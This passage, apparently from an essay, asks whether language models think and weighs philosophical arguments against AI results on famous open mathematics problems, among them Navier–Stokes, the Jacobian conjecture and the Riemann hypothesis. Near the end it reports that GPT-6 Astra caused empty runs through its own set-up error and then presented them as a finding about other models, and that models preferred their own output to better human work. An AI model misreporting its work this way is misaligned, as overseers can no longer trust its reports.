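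In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for the same difference in larger models by estimating which of five million training passages had most influenced a model's answers. For questions of fact, the influential passages often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, they rarely did, and instead tended to show how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or a piece of code. We don't say that a student who learns from a textbook's worked examples in this way is reciting.

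Memory is a poor explanation, though, of right answers to questions that nobody has answered, such as an open problem in mathematics.

### What would change their minds?

Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, thinks it insults the users of language models to say that the models only parrot text. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025), he asks whether we should believe that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can't tell competent language from parroting. He is responding to linguists who deny that models have learned language because the models can't draw the tree diagrams used in one theory of grammar. Lupyan notes that his five-year-old can't draw them either. He thinks the test should be how models use language, including whether they can work out what people think from what they say and persuade them to do things. His view could therefore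 be challenged by failures in using language, but not by failures at linguistics. His point about the diagrams is good, but users' judgments are weak evidence, since people also found ELIZA convincing. Claiming that models use language competently is also more modest than claiming that they think.

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that the model answered a question, and argue that answering a question requires knowledge, which requires belief. They don't start from how the model works, because if "just" predicting words ruled out thinking, "just" firing neurons would rule it out in brains too. They also don't give much weight to the models' mistakes, since people make mistakes and still think.

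According to Freire and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever hold that the impression of talking to somebody soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts with a language model. This suggests that their view would be weakened if the impression wore off in longer conversations. Freire and colleagues cite evidence that models become less accurate in long conversations, but add that even a consistent model wouldn't show that the impression was justified, because better performance might only strengthen the illusion. If so, no conversation could count in a machine's favour, and the disagreement would no longer be about how well machines talk.

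Freire and colleagues, who call the illusion linguistic pareidolia, also allow for other evidence, such as whether a model uses the information inside it reliably and whether that information causes its answers. The information did cause the models' answers in the Othello and Texas experiments, but the taxi network did not use its information reliably. Freire and colleagues also describe models' reasoning as limited in robustness, abstraction and transfer compared with people's. That was a fair summary of the models of 2024, but it is hard to reconcile with the results on scrambled competition problems and with GPT-6 Astra's success at learning unfamiliar games.

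Other critics have set easier or harder conditions. The Potemkin researchers published a procedure that anyone can run on a new model, and a model that applied definitions as well as it stated them would count against their view. Apple's researchers would have to withdraw their conclusion if a model kept to its method as the puzzles grew larger. Better answers from a machine trained only on text would never refute Bender's position. She would change her mind only if she saw a different kind of training, or if someone persuaded her that meaning doesn't depend on a speaker's intention. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue mathematically that recreating open-ended human thought by scaling up machine learning is computationally intractable. Test scores can't refute a proof either, although a critic can question whether its assumptions describe real machines, and a machine might think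 without recreating human thought.

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein take a more cautious position than Cappelen and Dever. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), they argue that language models have internal representations of the world under each of the main philosophical theories of representation, partly on the basis of experiments like the one with Othello. But having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act on them, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. If a model's choices changed whenever somebody reworded the options, that would be evidence against them. Some of Levinstein's earlier work is also less favorable to the claim about representations. In 2023 he and Daniel Herrmann tested programs meant to read from a model's activity whether it took a sentence to be true, and found that they failed when the word "not" was added.

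In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They defined this as competence across many fields. It doesn't require perfection, since no person is good at everything, or any resemblance to human beings. We judge one another's intelligence by what we say and do, and they saw no reason to judge machines differently.

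The obvious objection is one that Mancoridis and colleagues raised about exams, that a machine's abilities may not go together as a person's do. Evidence from many fields helps to answer this, since each new field a model masters leaves fewer places where it could have gaps. It would count against Chen and colleagues if successive generations of models failed a kind of problem that ordinary adults solve easily through text. The games in ARC-AGI-3 looked like such a problem in March 2026, but by September they no longer did.

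## Does solving open mathematical problems show thinking?

Solving an open mathematical problem looks like excellent evidence of thought, because nobody has written down a solution that a machine could recite. Winning at chess also looked like excellent evidence until Deep Blue did it by examining 200 million positions a second. Metz notes in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that people have long viewed advanced mathematics as a pinnacle of human achievement, and Newell, Shaw and Simon thought roughly the same of chess in 1958.

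*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best AI system scored 6 out of 10 on a set of unseen research problems, and that top mathematicians could do better. By the end of November, systems built on language models had settled several of the most famous questions in mathematics. Whether the argument against chess as a test of thinking also applies to mathematics depends on how the systems settled these questions, and some relied on search much more than others.

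### Sifting through curves

The records for elliptic curves most resemble Deep Blue. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians study its solutions where x and y are fractions. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found one with a rank of at least 28, and by 2024 the record had risen only to 29.

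In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Ava Howell, an engineer, used an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that this took them a few days and a relatively simple prompt, though both knew the subject well. Searchers have since found three curves of rank at least 32. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who helped find some of these, estimates in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. Deep Blue would have needed about 1,600 years to examine that many chess positions.

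All the new records use a technique from Elkies, who discovered that slicing a particular surface in the right way produces curves of high rank. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb calls AI a real participant in the search, but points out that the geometric object behind the records "was constructed by a human two decades ago". Nobody knows whether rank has an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped to find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks progress on this question would take a new idea, and Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that anyone, human or computer, has one.

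The chess argument applies here almost unchanged, because a person supplied the method and the machines worked through far more cases than anyone could by hand. In 1996, the year Deep Blue first played Kasparov, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory had already solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s. The program combined equations by fixed rules for about eight days until it reached a proof, and it could do nothing else. So solving an open problem isn't, by itself, strong evidence that a machine thinks.

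### Proposing, trying and checking

A language model looks for a proof by writing down an idea in ordinary mathematical prose, such as an intermediate claim that would make the main one easier to prove. It works through the idea, perhaps running a program to test it on examples, and repairs or abandons it if something fails. Many copies of the model can do this at once and share what they find. When they have a complete proof, a model can translate it into the programming language Lean, and a small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

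OpenAI described one such effort in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster.

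OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and message one another. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about frictionless fluids. The researchers then moved agents from other problems, gave them this solution, and used another program to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them among the groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

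This resembles game-tree search in that the agents generate possibilities, follow them up and drop the bad ones. But a chess program starts from a complete list of legal moves, about 30 in a typical position, while the model has to come up with its own ideas for the next step of a proof. A chess program can also score any position, but there is no such score for an unfinished proof. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is correct, but not that it will be useful, so the agents have to judge which attempts are worth continuing.

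The agents produced about 130 billion pieces of text, each a word or less, while working on Navier–Stokes. Deep Blue could examine that many positions in eleven minutes. If a proof offered only 30 options at each step, and one piece of text were enough to try each option, an exhaustive search would have run out of text before finishing the eighth step. A proof like this needs far more steps, so the agents must have tried only a tiny, well-chosen fraction of the possibilities. They did at least as much calculation as Deep Blue, since a large model may need a trillion multiplications for each piece of text, but they used it to choose what to try.

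It was still far more work than a person could do. Someone typing 40 words a minute without sleep would need well over 4,000 years to write that much. The effort is closer to a whole profession's than to one mathematician's, and a profession can succeed because many people are trying, even where any single member would probably fail.

A sceptic can accept all this and call it search guided by learned regularities. That is probably accurate, because the model learned from a great deal of mathematics which methods tend to work, and then tried many of them. But the description also fits the chess masters de Groot studied, and mathematicians, who spend years learning which methods tend to work before they try them on a new problem. Deep Blue's win lost its value as evidence of thinking because enormous calculation had replaced most of a master's judgement. In the Navier–Stokes proof, calculation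 on a huge scale seems to have produced something that serves the same purpose as judgement.

The agents also had human work to build on. Scientific American reports that two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had already seen that the outside force, which most experts ignored, might be a way to break the equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been pursuing that idea with Anthropic's models. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it thinks this unlikely and says the proofs differ significantly.

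### A formula that looked like a miracle

A smaller result is harder to attribute to the amount of computing. The Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, applies to rules that turn three numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It says that if such a rule is reversible locally, meaning that inputs very near each other never give the same output, then it is reversible everywhere. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in the social media post that gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. The rule is reversible locally, but it turns (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) into the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it is not reversible everywhere.

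*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle.

The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the rule, presented without explanation, looks like "a massive miracle". Checking it is extremely quick, but finding it by brute force looks highly unlikely. For the rule to be reversible close up, 1,329 quantities that depend on its coefficients must all equal zero, and three general formulas of this size have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

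Mathematicians soon found out why the counterexample works. If you multiply a linear expression by a quadratic one, you get a cubic. You can get the cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) in three different ways, because any of its three factors could be the linear expression. Three inputs therefore give the same output. But if you change one of these inputs very slightly, the factors of the cubic hardly change, so you can still tell which of them was the linear one. The counterexample is a version of this multiplication, cut down to three dimensions. Tao derives the whole formula from this multiplication, but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why one particular way of cutting it down works.

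The simple structure behind the formula makes it even less likely that Fable found it by luck. We can't tell from the formula whether Fable used that structure to find it, and a person had to ask the right question. Still, something in the process must have narrowed the possibilities enormously, and when a mathematician does that, we usually credit insight.

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that AI systems don't explain their answers, including this one. That is a fair criticism when the answer is only a formula. But discovering something and explaining it are different abilities, and machines can help with both. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check some of the calculations.

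### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. If each whole number *x* had a chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498, a difference of about 129. The hypothesis implies that this difference never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. The square root of a million is 1,000.

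On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted it.

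Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, compares the result to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, which he calls an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. He argues that Claude couldn't have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. He also says the proof depended on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in medicine or business, and that nobody has yet drawn any new technique from it.

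His point about guidance is the strongest. According to Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started the search in a simpler setting, then moved it to one that seemed to let him combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that proved crucial. So some of the thinking was certainly Alpöge's. A doctoral student with an attentive supervisor also thinks, but we learn less about the student from the thesis than we would if the student had worked without that help.

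The 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October involved much less supervision, since most came from a single prompt. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted them with the months of expert-guided work on that problem. A model can try and abandon many approaches before it answers a single prompt, but nobody tells it which ones to abandon.

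Marcus's charge of brute force is weaker. He mentions the proof's length, which Alpöge had given as more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the real one was about 60,000. A proof's length also doesn't show how much searching went into it. The search through 10¹⁹ elliptic curves ended in equations that fit on a few lines, and a writer who never backtracks can fill thousands of pages without searching for anything. Claude also isn't a special-purpose machine like Deep Blue. Lean is special-purpose, but its job was to check the proof.

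It's also too early to say that the proof contains no new ideas, because hardly anyone can read it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thinks that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, and that this will probably take years. Encouragingly, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have unpacked an earlier machine proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, and that one of them called the implications "staggering".

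Mathematicians judge these proofs mostly on correctness, usefulness and understanding, and rarely on whether the machine thinks. Their wish for an explanation is still relevant to that question. When a student produces a correct proof that nobody can follow, we ask the student to explain it. A proof checker can confirm that every step is valid, but this doesn't show whether anything understood why the steps lead to the conclusion.

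### Work that no program can check

A wrong proof fails when it is checked, and the model can try again, but most intellectual work has no such check. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six fell short, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

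In an earlier round of the study, the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from that round in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Davidson thought that a thinker has to understand that it could be mistaken, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't seem to have considered that the mistake might be its own. People make this error too, but a good researcher who saw a fifth of the runs come back empty would check the set-up first.

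These results fit the mathematical ones better than they seem. Reusing existing ideas and trusting a first attempt do little harm when a program rejects every wrong answer and the model can make thousands more attempts. Without the program, the model has to judge its own answers, which it seems to do badly.

This evidence against thought should be treated with caution. Epoch tested models that anyone can use, whereas OpenAI's results came from stronger internal ones, and in the Navier–Stokes case from thousands of copies working together. Many intelligent people would also fall short of the standard Epoch sets for its staff. But the study does suggest that success in mathematics doesn't reliably predict how well a machine will do at work where it has to decide for itself what a good result looks like.

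### Is a proof better evidence than a conversation?

A proof avoids the main weaknesses of the conversation tests. The judges in those tests took slang and spelling mistakes as signs of a human mind, but Lean accepts or rejects a proof whatever character the model is playing. Memorised text also explains good small talk much better than it explains a solution that nobody had written. The Navier–Stokes and Jacobian results are therefore better evidence of thought than GPT-4.5's success at passing for a student.

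An unthinking machine might still have produced these solutions. Before 1997, people badly underestimated what such a machine could do at chess, and they may be making the same mistake about mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who says the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky adds that critics can therefore no longer suggest that AI is picking off famous problems that happen to be easy for it. Naming the problem in advance does answer that worry, but it doesn't show that solving the problem requires thinking, since people had also chosen chess in advance.

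Mathematics is also a narrower test than conversation, though it is broader than chess, and models that do well at it do well at other things. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, finds GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics and only slightly behind Claude Fable 5.1 in programming. But a machine can test its programs by running them, much as it can test its proofs. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, success at one testable task is strong evidence of ability at others, but much weaker evidence of ability at tasks that can't be tested this way.

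No program can check whether somebody would mind being compared to a winter's day, so Turing's examiner had to judge the answer, and the machine had to give it without knowing whether it would pass. Conversation is weaker evidence than a proof when the questions are easy, but it can test this kind of judgement, and it can cover mathematics too. An examiner could ask a machine which step of its proof would fail under a weaker assumption, or why it gave up on a simpler approach. If Claude could lead a number theorist through the 17 million lines and answer all their questions, that would be much better evidence of thought than the lines alone.
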